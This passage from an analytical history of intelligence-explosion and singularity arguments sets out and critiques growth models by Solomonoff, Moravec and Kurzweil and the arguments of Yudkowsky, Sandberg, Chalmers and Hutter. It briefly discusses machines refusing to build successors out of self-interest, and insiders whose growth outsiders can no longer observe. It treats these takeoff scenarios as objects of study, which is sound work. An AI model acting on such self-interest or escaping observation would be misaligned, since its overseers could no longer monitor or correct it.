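The disagreement about speed was more fundamental, and it concerned the gap in Good's step 4. Hanson pointed out that people who improve something usually start with the easiest changes, so the work gets harder as they go. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, yet hardware had not begun to improve faster. The philosopher Max More noted that human researchers already had human-level intelligence and had not built anything smarter, so a machine at their level might not do so quickly either. Fast-thinking machines would also have to wait for experiments, raise money and win the cooperation of slower people and institutions. He expected a surge of progress, with no sudden break.

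Vinge's reply to More included a scenario in which AI never reaches even the human level. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

E = k log H.

If software effectiveness grows only as the logarithm of hardware power, then doubling hardware power every two years produces only linear growth in effectiveness. Vinge took this possibility seriously but did not claim that it was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of software effectiveness. When he ranked his scenarios that September, he put a very hard takeoff, or extremely abrupt transition, first. Second was a future with no singularity because people never learn to manage complex software. He suggested watching how engineers built their largest systems. He would expect the singularity if they turned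 to methods more like biology, but would bet against it if they kept to deterministic methods. Today's neural networks look more like the biological kind because their behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, but that doesn't show that their effectiveness grows faster than the logarithm of hardware power.

In the email discussion, Hanson also challenged Yudkowsky's four-year sum, asking whose computing power was supposed to shorten the doubling time. If it was all of humanity's, doubling times should have fallen as the population tripled after 1930, but they had not kept pace. If it was only that of people working on hardware, hiring twice as many of them should halve the doubling time, which he thought nobody would expect. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the sum as an illustration of positive feedback, not a realistic scenario. He still held that positive feedback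 speeds things up and tends to push them to extremes. Sullivan replied that the feedback already existed, since engineers use each generation of chips to design the next. He saw no reason why replacing the engineers would make the growth explosive instead of merely exponential.

Hanson made a similar complaint about the comparison with natural selection, which he took to mean that progress speeds up with the processors that carry it out. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on economic growth. Hal Finney, another participant, suggested that computers might not yet have passed the threshold at which their simulations matter. He expected those simulations to be larger and more detailed than any a human mind could hold,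 as well as faster. Hanson thought that even if processor speed and progress were linked, somebody would have to work out how strong the link was before it could establish Vinge's dates.

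## 1985 to 2005: equations that link knowledge and computing power

Hanson had asked how strongly faster processors speed up progress, a quantity missing from Vinge's argument. Between 1985 and 2005, three authors put that link into equations. In all of their models, knowledge about computers makes computers more powerful, which in turn adds to that knowledge. Growth can be steady, accelerate or become infinite by a particular date, depending on how strongly knowledge and computing power respond to each other.

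### Solomonoff's infinity point

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts from a machine that solves problems about as well as a human in fields such as computer science. People then buy more and more of these machines, which join human computer scientists in making computing cheaper.

Let c be the size of this mixed community and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the yearly budget for new machines, on a scale where R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Solomonoff's two equations are

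dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

In the first, the community grows by whatever the budget buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of scientists working on it. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years with the human community alone, which makes A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173 a year. Dividing the second equation by the first gives x in terms of c, and putting that back into the first gives

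dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

The c² term makes growth explosive because, once the community is large, it adds members at a rate that rises with the square of its size. For any positive budget, c reaches infinity in a finite time, at what Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He put this at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. Solving the equation again gives slightly shorter times of 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years.

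Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about 100 million dollars by 2025. A budget of ten million dollars a year would then give R = 0.1, which puts the infinity point about 11 years later, around 2036.

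He did not expect an actual infinity. In science, he wrote, an infinity usually means that the equations stop being valid nearby. He worried most about the assumption that costs would keep falling exponentially, since the fall had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But in his equation the first tenfold increase takes almost ten years and the second takes about one more. Even this cautious forecast therefore requires the cost of computing to halve every two weeks by the end of that last year, which means chip technology would have to change faster than anyone could build a factory.

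The budget, R, also limits how independent these machines are. If R is zero, c stays at 1 and costs keep halving every four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) credits Solomonoff with a toy model like Yudkowsky's four-year sum, in which machine labour alone sets the pace, but Solomonoff's equations include human scientists and someone who keeps paying for machines.

### Moravec's equations

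The roboticist Hans Moravec left out the money. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used only two variables, world knowledge W and computing power V, and chose units that remove the constants. He assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor:

V = exp(W),

where exp(W) means e to the power W. His reason was that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If a better algorithm gets the same result with half the computation, and a better chip layout gets twice the computation out of the same number of gates, the two together give a fourfold improvement.

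The outcome then depends on who produces the knowledge. If a constant number of people produce it at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1. Knowledge then grows linearly, W = t, and computing power grows exponentially, V = exp(t), doubling at regular intervals as Moore's law describes.

If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their power, then dW/dt = V = exp(W). Moving the W terms to one side gives

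exp(−W) dW = dt,

and integrating gives exp(−W) = −t, if t = 0 is the date of the singularity and earlier dates are negative. So

W = −ln(−t) and V = −1/t.

Computing power is one divided by the time remaining. It is 1 when one unit of time is left, 2 when half a unit is left and 4 when a quarter is left. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so it takes half as long as the one before. Yudkowsky's sum of 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... years follows the same pattern, starting four years before the end.

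Moravec thought it most realistic that people keep working at their steady pace while computers gradually overtake them:

dW/dt = 1 + V.

The 1 is the human contribution and V is the machines'. Substituting exp(W) for V and integrating gives t = −ln(1 + exp(−W)), and therefore

V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1).

Long before the singularity, this function is almost the same as exp(t), so an observer would see only Moore's law. Close to the singularity, it approaches −1/t, as if the people were not there.

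The machines' share of new knowledge is V/(1 + V), and substituting the solution for V reduces this to exp(t). The share is therefore an ordinary exponential that reaches 100 per cent at the singularity. If computing power doubled every 18 months in the old days, the share also doubles every 18 months, and the model gives these values:

| Time before the singularity | Machines' share of new knowledge | Doubling time of computing power at that moment |
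|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 17.8 months |
| 5 years | 10% | 16.2 months |
| 18 months | 50% | 9 months |
| 2.7 months | 90% | 1.8 months |
| 8 days | 99% | 5 days |

For most of this period, the doubling time is almost useless as a warning. Five years before the end it is only a tenth shorter, a change that would be hard to separate from ordinary variation in the chip industry. The machines' share, V/(1 + V), is a better indicator if someone can measure it. It is a share of the knowledge that makes computers better, so code written or hours worked could be misleading measures. Machines could do most of either at a company while people still supplied most of the ideas that mattered.

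In the model, autonomy is also a matter of degree. People keep contributing a constant amount of effort, but the singularity still occurs because their share of the total shrinks toward zero.

Moravec called the assumption V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge may take more and more computation. When he tried weaker links, he still found a singularity if computing power V grew as the exponential of the square root of W, or even of its fourth root. Setting V = W gave only ordinary exponential growth, but to his surprise V = W² produced a singularity again. This case arises if each computer's power and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Then dW/dt = 1 + W², and W = tan(t), which goes to infinity at t = π/2.

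### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used the link that Moravec had found too weak for a singularity. He set out the mathematics more fully in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. There V is the number of calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is knowledge about designing and building computers. Both are proportional to each other's effects:

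V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so

W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t),

where W₀ is the starting value. The machines in this model produce all the new knowledge, as they do in Moravec's second case, yet the result is only an exponential. Complete automation is not enough for a mathematical singularity. The outcome also depends on how much each addition to knowledge improves the machines.

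Kurzweil considered his assumption conservative, since he agreed that innovations usually multiply. A plain exponential also failed to match his data. He had plotted the calculating speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines from the whole twentieth century, and the doubling time shortened from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and about one year by 2001. To explain this, he added the resources spent on computation, N, which also grow exponentially:

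N = c₃ exp(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV.

Now dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W, so the percentage growth rate of W is itself growing exponentially. Integrating gives

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(exp(c₄t) − 1)],

an exponential inside an exponential. The second exponential comes from outside the loop. Nothing in the equations explains why spending should keep growing, and if N levelled off, W would go back to growing at a constant percentage rate. Kurzweil's answer is that more powerful technology makes the economy grow exponentially, which pays for the computers, but he did not turn that into an equation.

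He also worked out what happens if knowledge feeds back more strongly. If dW/dt = Wᵃ with a greater than 1, then collecting the W terms and integrating gives

W = 1/[(a − 1)(T − t)]^(1/(a − 1)),

which is infinite at the date T. An exponential link, dW/dt = Cᵂ with C greater than 1, has a singularity too. With C = e, this is Moravec's second case.

Kurzweil rejected these solutions. He found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world with apparently finite matter and energy, and he thought the historical trend fitted a double exponential. In the 2001 essay he had already written that growth rates after the Singularity would be extraordinarily large but finite, so his Singularity is not a mathematical singularity and fails the strong definition. He describes it as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, but an exponential has no such phase, because the apparent bend moves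 to a later date when the curve is redrawn with a vertical axis that covers a larger range. Kurzweil partly allowed for this by saying that the break appears only from the limited perspective of people today, which makes his version, like Vinge's, an effect on observers.

The appendix has a second route to the double exponential. Kurzweil argued that knowledge has a network effect. When a network such as the internet has n users, each benefits roughly in proportion to log n, so its total value grows as n log n. This led him to

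dW/dt = W + W ln W,

and he gave the solution as W = exp(exp(t)). The two don't match. Writing u for ln W turns the equation into du/dt = 1 + u, whose solution is u = C exp(t) − 1, so that

W = exp(C exp(t) − 1),

with C set by the starting value. The solution he printed belongs to dW/dt = W ln W, without the first W. The slip is harmless for his argument, since both are double exponentials and neither reaches infinity.

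Kurzweil's choice of network effect matters far more. He considered Bob Metcalfe's rule, under which a network's value grows as the square of its number of users, but rejected it as overstated. If he had used it, the equation would have contained W², and W would have reached infinity in finite time. In this model, whether there is a singularity depends on how much more useful a network becomes to each user when it doubles in size.

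### A test for infinity

All of these cases come down to one test. Suppose knowledge grows at a positive rate that depends only on how much there already is:

dW/dt = f(W).

A small increase dW then takes a time of dW/f(W), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed. The total time from W₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times,

T = ∫ dW/f(W), taken from W₀ to infinity.

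If the integral converges to a finite number, there is a singularity at T. If the integral grows without limit, W may become arbitrarily large but is finite on every date.

Each doubling of W takes the same time with f(W) = W and half as long as the one before with f(W) = W². Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time only in the second case, where W reaches a singularity. With f(W) = W ln W, the doublings also keep getting shorter, but after the first few their lengths shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series with no finite sum. W then grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time, which is why Kurzweil's network model has no singularity. Squaring the logarithm, to give f(W) = W (ln W)², produces a singularity again.

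Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found a tidy way to show what happens just above an exponent of 1. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and started from x = 1:

dx/dt = x^((n + 1)/n), which gives x = [n/(n − t)]ⁿ.

The singularity comes at t = n, which is t = 1 for an exponent of 2, t = 10 for 1.1 and t = 100 for 1.01. As the exponent approaches 1, the time of the singularity increases without limit and the formula turns into the ordinary exponential. Moravec also gave the correct solution of Kurzweil's network equation, which is exp(exp(t) − 1) for a starting value of 1. He found that a series of ever weaker logarithmic factors can repeatedly speed up the growth without causing a singularity.

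### The knife-edge

Economists call a result that holds for only one exact value of a parameter a knife-edge. When a quantity's rate of increase follows a power law in its current size, exponential growth is a knife-edge because it requires an exponent of exactly 1. With a larger exponent the quantity reaches infinity in finite time, and with a smaller one it eventually falls behind every exponential. This is a problem for Kurzweil, whose model of steady doubling gave no reason for the exponent to be exactly 1. It is equally a problem for anyone who predicts a singularity from an exponent slightly above 1, because a small error in the estimate could mean there is no singularity.

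Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes how some economists have used the knife-edge to argue for exponential growth. If the exponent is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at some future date. If it is below 1, knowledge was zero at some date in the finite past. They thought both were impossible, and only an exponent of 1 avoids both. Sandberg replies that a simplified model can describe a century well and be wrong before or after it, so implausible results for distant dates are no reason to rule out an exponent.

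Moravec's formula weakens the objection. Changing the exponent sharply shifts the date when x becomes infinite, but only gradually changes how much x grows by any fixed date. Halfway to the singularity, x has only doubled with an exponent of 2, but it has grown about a thousandfold with an exponent of 1.1 and about 10³⁰-fold with 1.01. In that last case, something else would surely have stopped the growth long before the singularity, and an exponential would have described it adequately until then.

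The relationship also need not be a power law. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that growth of the form A ln A, which is faster than exponential but has no singularity, looks like an extreme coincidence only if a power law is assumed. Such growth could arise naturally if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from each other. However, according to the same paper, the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and small losses from duplicated work could push a process out of it.

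Kurzweil's figures illustrate why historical data alone can't settle whether growth follows a power law or a double exponential. A power law with an exponent above 1 makes the doubling time fall in a straight line to zero, whereas his fitted double exponential makes it fall by a constant percentage each year and never reach zero. His doubling times were three years in about 1930, two in 1958 and one in 2000, if the first two are dated to the middle of their periods. A straight line through the first and last points gives 2.2 years for 1958 and reaches zero in 2035. An exponential decline through the same points gives 1.9 years for 1958 and about seven months for 2035. Both fit the middle figure well, but only the straight line, which corresponds to an exponent of only about 1.04, leads to a singularity. More recent work, such as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence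 Explosion?*, instead uses data on research effort to estimate the strength of the feedback.

### Finite matter and finite steps

Kurzweil's objection to infinity applies to all finite-time singularities and, in the long run, to exponential growth as well. Sandberg notes that the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. The growth of anything that needs matter must eventually slow to that pace. Knowledge might exceed that pace for longer, since it needs little matter. Physics limits how much information a region can hold, but the limit is high, at about 10⁴³ bits for a one-kilogram system one metre in size. There may also be only finitely many useful facts to discover, in which case knowledge would follow an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off.

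Kurzweil replied that each technology levels off but a new one takes over, as integrated circuits took over from separate transistors. He accepted that matter and energy set an ultimate limit, but claimed that computing would not get near it during the twenty-first century.

Others, including Sandberg, answer that a finite-time singularity marks a date before which something outside the model has to take over, and that the infinity was never meant literally. The economist Michael Kremer's population model is a historical example. In it, better technology feeds more people, and more people make more inventions. With income per head fixed at subsistence, the increase in the population L per unit of time is proportional to L², which produces a finite-time singularity. Kremer found that percentage growth rates over the past million years had been roughly proportional to population. The model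 described a real acceleration, but in the 1970s population growth slowed and fell below the curve.

The growth that a model of this kind predicts depends on how close to the singularity its equations still hold. In Moravec's mixed case with an 18-month doubling time, computing power grows about 25-fold between the point where machines produce half of new knowledge and one month before the singularity. This growth takes 17 months, compared with seven years at the old rate. If the equations held until one second before the singularity, 39 years of progress at the old rate would occur in 18 months. Either change would be dramatic, but most of the growth that makes the singularity look limitless occurs in the final second, when the model is least believable.

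*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies a practical reason for the equations to fail early. In a differential equation, any new knowledge improves the computers immediately. Real improvement comes in rounds, because someone or something has to design a better system, build it and put it to work. If the length of a round, called the generation time, can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there is no singularity, however large the additions become. Even the W² rule then gives only double-exponential growth.

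A singularity requires the rounds to take a finite total time while the improvements add up to infinity. Round lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on have a finite sum, but lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do not. The improvements can be small, since adding the same amount in every round is enough. The paper describes it as very unlikely that round lengths can approach zero. It estimates that a round takes seconds for an AI system that improves the software around a fixed model, months for one that improves training, and decades for a new way of printing chips. Each round at the chip factory also takes at least three months, the fixed time for its physical work.

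### Which history to count

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) attacked the evidence for accelerating technological progress. He compared his life since 1956 with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and the first computers, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent. He had mainly seen the arrival of the contraceptive pill and the growth of information technology. By this measure, progress had slowed. He thought the steep rise in charts of productivity since 1750 recorded the spread of capitalism rather than technological progress.

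Nordmann also objected to extrapolating trends without looking at what limits them. Between 2002 and 2006, the rate at which people could send signals directly from the brain to a computer rose from 2 bits a minute to 40, and some forecasters concluded that it would match speech by 2020. He replied that sending those bits took intense concentration, and that removing the effort would require a far better understanding of how thoughts relate to processes in the brain.

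Readers who commented on the article disputed his selection. One listed dozens of changes since 1957, from heart pacemakers to satellite navigation, and argued that people forget small improvements because there are so many. Another pointed out that the comparison proves nothing without a measure of how much each invention matters. Kurzweil's curves have a similar weakness, because they also depend on what he chose to plot. The most useful reply was that a history of accelerating technology is only supporting evidence. Moravec's mixed case has almost no acceleration until a few years before the singularity, so a flat record wouldn't refute it, though it wouldn't support it either. Without a record of acceleration, Kurzweil would lose his main reason for preferring a double exponential.

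### What "world knowledge" measures

Despite its name, W is much narrower than a world model. In Kurzweil's appendix, it covers only the knowledge needed to design and build computers, which the equations reduce to a single number. The equations have no term for a designer's mistakes or the tests that correct them, so W can't be wrong. They include the positive feedback in the five-part definition but omit the negative feedback that keeps a model accurate.

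Nobody has an independent way to measure W. Someone could define it as the logarithm of computing power, which would make Moravec's V = exp(W) true by definition, or as computing power itself, which would do the same for Kurzweil's V = c₁W. The real disagreement appears when W is removed. Since V = exp(W) means that dV/dt = V × dW/dt, Moravec's machines-only case becomes

dV/dt = V²,

while Kurzweil's basic model becomes

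dV/dt = c₁c₂V.

In Moravec's version, computers that are twice as powerful double the percentage rate of improvement. In Kurzweil's they leave it unchanged.

Both versions assume that the rate at which computers produce knowledge is directly proportional to their speed. *Sustained Strong Recursion* questions this with a thought experiment in which engineers at the chip maker Intel have only computers from 1998. It guesses that they would still add transistors much faster than the industry did in 1998, though its author admits to never having worked at Intel. If that guess is right, chip design sped up in those years mostly for reasons other than the speed of the designers' computers. That would fit Moravec's mixed case while V is still small, but would count against a model in which machines had been doing all the work since 1900.

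The choice of scale affects the shape of the curve more than whether a singularity exists. If a measure of ability goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that this equivalence fails when one measure has a ceiling and the other doesn't. For example, if a system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity, its success rate only reaches 100 per cent. Such an infinity would be physically possible and perhaps not very important.

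Even unlimited computing power might not change much outside computing. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, John Q (2005) argued that its effect on growth depends on how demand for computation responds to price. If a 10 per cent fall in price makes people buy more than 10 per cent more computation, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and general growth eventually rises towards the growth rate of computing. If they buy less than 10 per cent more, computing's share shrinks, and computers end up doing much the same jobs as before at almost no cost. The knife-edge is the case between these two, where the response is almost exactly proportional and growth continues at its familiar rate of about 3 per cent a year. He thought demand had so far responded slightly more than proportionally. He suggested that the response might stay close to proportional because many problems may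 come to resemble weather forecasting, where each equal step in accuracy needs several times as much computation as the last.

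## 2007 to 2015: the definitions are separated and the argument is stated in premises

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for Moravec's infinities, Kurzweil's exponential trends, Vinge's limit on prediction and Good's series of machines, often without saying which they meant. Over the next eight years several authors separated these ideas and wrote out the case for an intelligence explosion premise by premise, so that critics could see where it might fail.

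### Three schools

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky divided the three main meanings of "singularity" into schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim, because he found it annoying when they were mixed together.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past did. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can date future technologies fairly precisely. |
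| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the result will be stranger than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as intelligent could predict a superhuman one, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and progress runs at the speed of transistors until it meets physical limits. |

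The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending Moore's law to 2099, long after machines become smarter than people, contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such forecasts. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, which holds that progress would outpace the old curve once such machines existed. The event-horizon and explosion claims conflict too, because the explosion claim predicts a rapid climb to the limits of physics.

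Yudkowsky illustrated the event horizon with the chess computer Deep Blue. A person has to play chess at Deep Blue's level to know where it will move, but a weak player can still be almost certain of losing to it. People might likewise foresee some results of superhuman intelligence without knowing how it would bring them about.

The strong explosion claim uses the same threshold as a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others on average, a single improvement starts a chain that dies out after about ten in total. If each leads to 1.01, the average number keeps growing, and the thousandth generation contains about 21,000 improvements. How long this takes also depends on the time between one improvement and the next.

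Yudkowsky rejected defining the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, because nothing interesting seemed to follow from that definition. The five-part definition is open to the same objection, since even a very slow self-sufficient factory would meet it.

### Nine meanings, only one of them infinite

Sandberg counted nine meanings. Three match Yudkowsky's schools. The others are:

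- technology that speeds up its own development
- the arrival of superintelligence, by whatever route
- a shift to a new form of organisation
- a crisis caused by growing complexity
- the point where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow
- infinite progress in a finite time.

He thought few people, if any, found the last of these plausible. Critics who dismiss the singularity as physically impossible are therefore mostly attacking a version that hardly anyone defends. Infinities are still common in the equations because even slightly increasing returns tend to produce them.

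In Sandberg's simplest model, machine intelligence rises at a steady rate, but people are bad at noticing differences below the human level. Suppose machines gain one point a year on a scale where almost all humans score between 99 and 101. After seeming unintelligent for a century, they would pass from the bottom of the human range to the top in two years. Observers would see a sudden leap, although the machines had improved no faster than before.

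Hanson's model also avoids infinities. He fitted the history of the world economy to three periods of exponential growth. The economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each transition made growth 100 to 250 times faster. If another transition sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. On this view, several singularities have already happened, in the sense of shifts to a new form of organisation. However, the forecast extrapolates from only two earlier transitions.

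Other attempts to find a date in historical data have fared worse. Several authors fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity, including Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in their 1960 paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Population stopped following such curves around 1970. Gerald Hawkins used five data points to propose an equation in which each gap between major shifts in human thought is a quarter as long as the last, so the dates converge on 2053.

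Sandberg doubted that data of this kind could support or refute an intelligence explosion, which need not continue any existing trend. He also noted that hardly anyone had modelled how one would happen, and thought that doing so might be the most important and hardest problem in the field.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers offered an argument instead of a growth curve. It uses his three levels of machine intelligence: AI is at least as intelligent as a human, AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ is superintelligent.

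1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line of the argument has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. Chalmers defined the term narrowly because the argument would be nearly trivial if "defeater" meant anything that might prevent a singularity.

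For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, that is, simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, human designers should be able to produce it faster. This second argument is weaker because, as Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out, intelligence might evolve extremely rarely, and people would find themselves on a planet where it had evolved however rare that was. In his later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

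The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Machine learning is probably extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

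Emulation gives the strongest support for the first premise but does not directly support the second, because beyond some point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers replied that emulated brains could run on faster hardware, work in large groups and help researchers find an extendible method. That is plausible, but the step from AI to AI+ could then require a second invention.

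### The proportionality thesis

The third premise restates Good's argument that each machine can design a better one. This requires what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach AI++, which takes 49 generations if AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence and each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer.

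All this assumes that intelligence is measurable. A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. The published paper defines all three, but only by comparison with humans on an unspecified scale. The scale matters, because if the thesis is true on one scale, it will almost certainly be false on another, such as the logarithm of the first.

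Chalmers therefore gave a version of the argument that does not depend on general intelligence. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, because better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming. It also requires a link between that capacity and something people care about, such as scientific reasoning. A weak link is enough, and he thought one more plausible for science than for happiness.

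A simple model shows how much depends on the thesis. Let human intelligence be 1, and suppose that humans can build a machine with an intelligence of 1.1. After that, a machine with intelligence Iₙ can build a successor with intelligence

Iₙ₊₁ = 1.1 × Iₙᵖ.

If p = 1, design ability keeps pace with intelligence, as the thesis requires. If p is below 1, design ability grows more slowly. Each percentage gain is then roughly p times the one before, and intelligence never exceeds

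1.1^(1/(1 − p)).

| p | Highest level, as a multiple of human intelligence | Generations needed to reach 100 times human intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | no limit | 26 |
| 1 | no limit | 49 |
| 0.99 | about 13,800 | 66 |
| 0.98 | about 117 | 168 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | never |

With p = 0.5, the gains are about 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, and the series ends about 21 per cent above the human level. With p = 0.9, the series ends at only 2.6 times the human level, even though doubling a designer's intelligence still makes its best successor 87 per cent more intelligent, an almost proportionate increase.

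A larger first step lowers the value required. If humans could build a machine twice as intelligent as themselves, a value of about 0.85 would be enough to reach a hundredfold increase.

Chalmers expected gains to grow rather than shrink. He argued that small differences in design ability have large effects, since Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing of importance. But that example only shows that some abilities have thresholds. It doesn't compare a designer's intelligence with that of the thing designed, which is what p measures.

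One commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates increases of at least a fixed size, so McDermott would have to argue that machines can't keep producing them. Chalmers was disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the argument might largely depend on it. The philosopher David Thorstad later criticized the thesis, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his critique explains.

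A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher, and training teachers is part of teaching, so there should be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubted that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and thought the capacity of the human brain might impose a limit anyway. Machines that design machines might have no such limit, but the argument has the same form in both cases, so anyone applying it to machines would have to show that.

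### What could stop the machines from building successors

Even if the thesis is true, an ability has no effect unless somebody uses it. Chalmers divided defeaters into unfavourable situations, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money, and a lack of motivation, which he thought more likely. People might not want to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

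The machines might also be unwilling to create better AI, either because their designers made them so or because they concluded, like the selfish machine in Good's 1962 essay, that a successor would be against their interests. Chalmers allowed that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create better AI might be enough to start an explosion if it came first. If it did not, other AI+ systems might be able to block it.

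The argument therefore doesn't require autonomous machines. If engineers ordered each machine to design the next, the premises could all be true and the conclusion would still follow. Goal autonomy would make human reluctance less of an obstacle, but the machines' own reluctance could then become one. Chalmers considered building machines that answer questions or carry out set tasks and have no goals of their own. He thought they might be a safer first step but expected autonomous systems to follow eventually.

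### Faster or more intelligent

Chalmers doesn't count a machine as more intelligent if it only runs faster. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter took up this distinction. In a speed explosion, computing resources increase rapidly, whereas in an intelligence explosion, intelligence rises rapidly far beyond the human level. Hutter imagined a society of software minds ("insiders") in a simulated world and ordinary humans ("outsiders") outside it.

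If more computing power speeds up the whole simulation evenly, the insiders think faster, but everything around them speeds up too. They notice no change unless they can see the outside world, which appears to slow down. If the speed goes to infinity on a certain date, as in Moravec's equations, they live through an endless future before that date without having to become more intelligent.

What outsiders see depends on where the computing power comes from. In an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. Outsiders can record what happens and play it back slowly, but they keep falling further behind and eventually can measure only coarse properties such as heat. The insiders would also have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more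 matter into computers, and outsiders must compete for it or flee. Hutter thought that outsiders might see intelligence increase up to a point, but that neither group would witness it becoming infinite.

Chalmers was less pessimistic in his reply. He argued that insiders would probably have some unaccelerated process to compare themselves with, and that better algorithms would bring changes in quality that they could notice. He also described a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. It would think about 160 million times faster than they did, and even without better ideas it would be far beyond any human in practice, so the distinction between speed and intelligence would hardly matter.

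Hutter pointed out that if only the thinker speeds up, and not its surroundings, its decisions become better reasoned but less informed, measured by its own time. A chemist who thought a thousand times faster, but whose experiments still took a day, would have about two years and nine months to think between results. The extra time would help at first, but eventually the chemist would run out of useful things to do with the old data. In terms of the five-part definition, extra computation helps less and less unless feedback from the world speeds up too.

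Intelligence may also have a ceiling. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a player who never makes a mistake, however fast they think. Hutter's general measure scores an agent between 0 and 1 by its expected performance across all possible environments, with more weight on simple ones. AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible decisions but needs infinite computing power, has the highest score. Real machines can only approach that score. Hutter doubted that humans were already close to the maximum but couldn't rule it out. If they were, superhuman machines would be faster and better informed, but people could still understand them by watching a recording in slow motion.

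### Reward, model and optimiser

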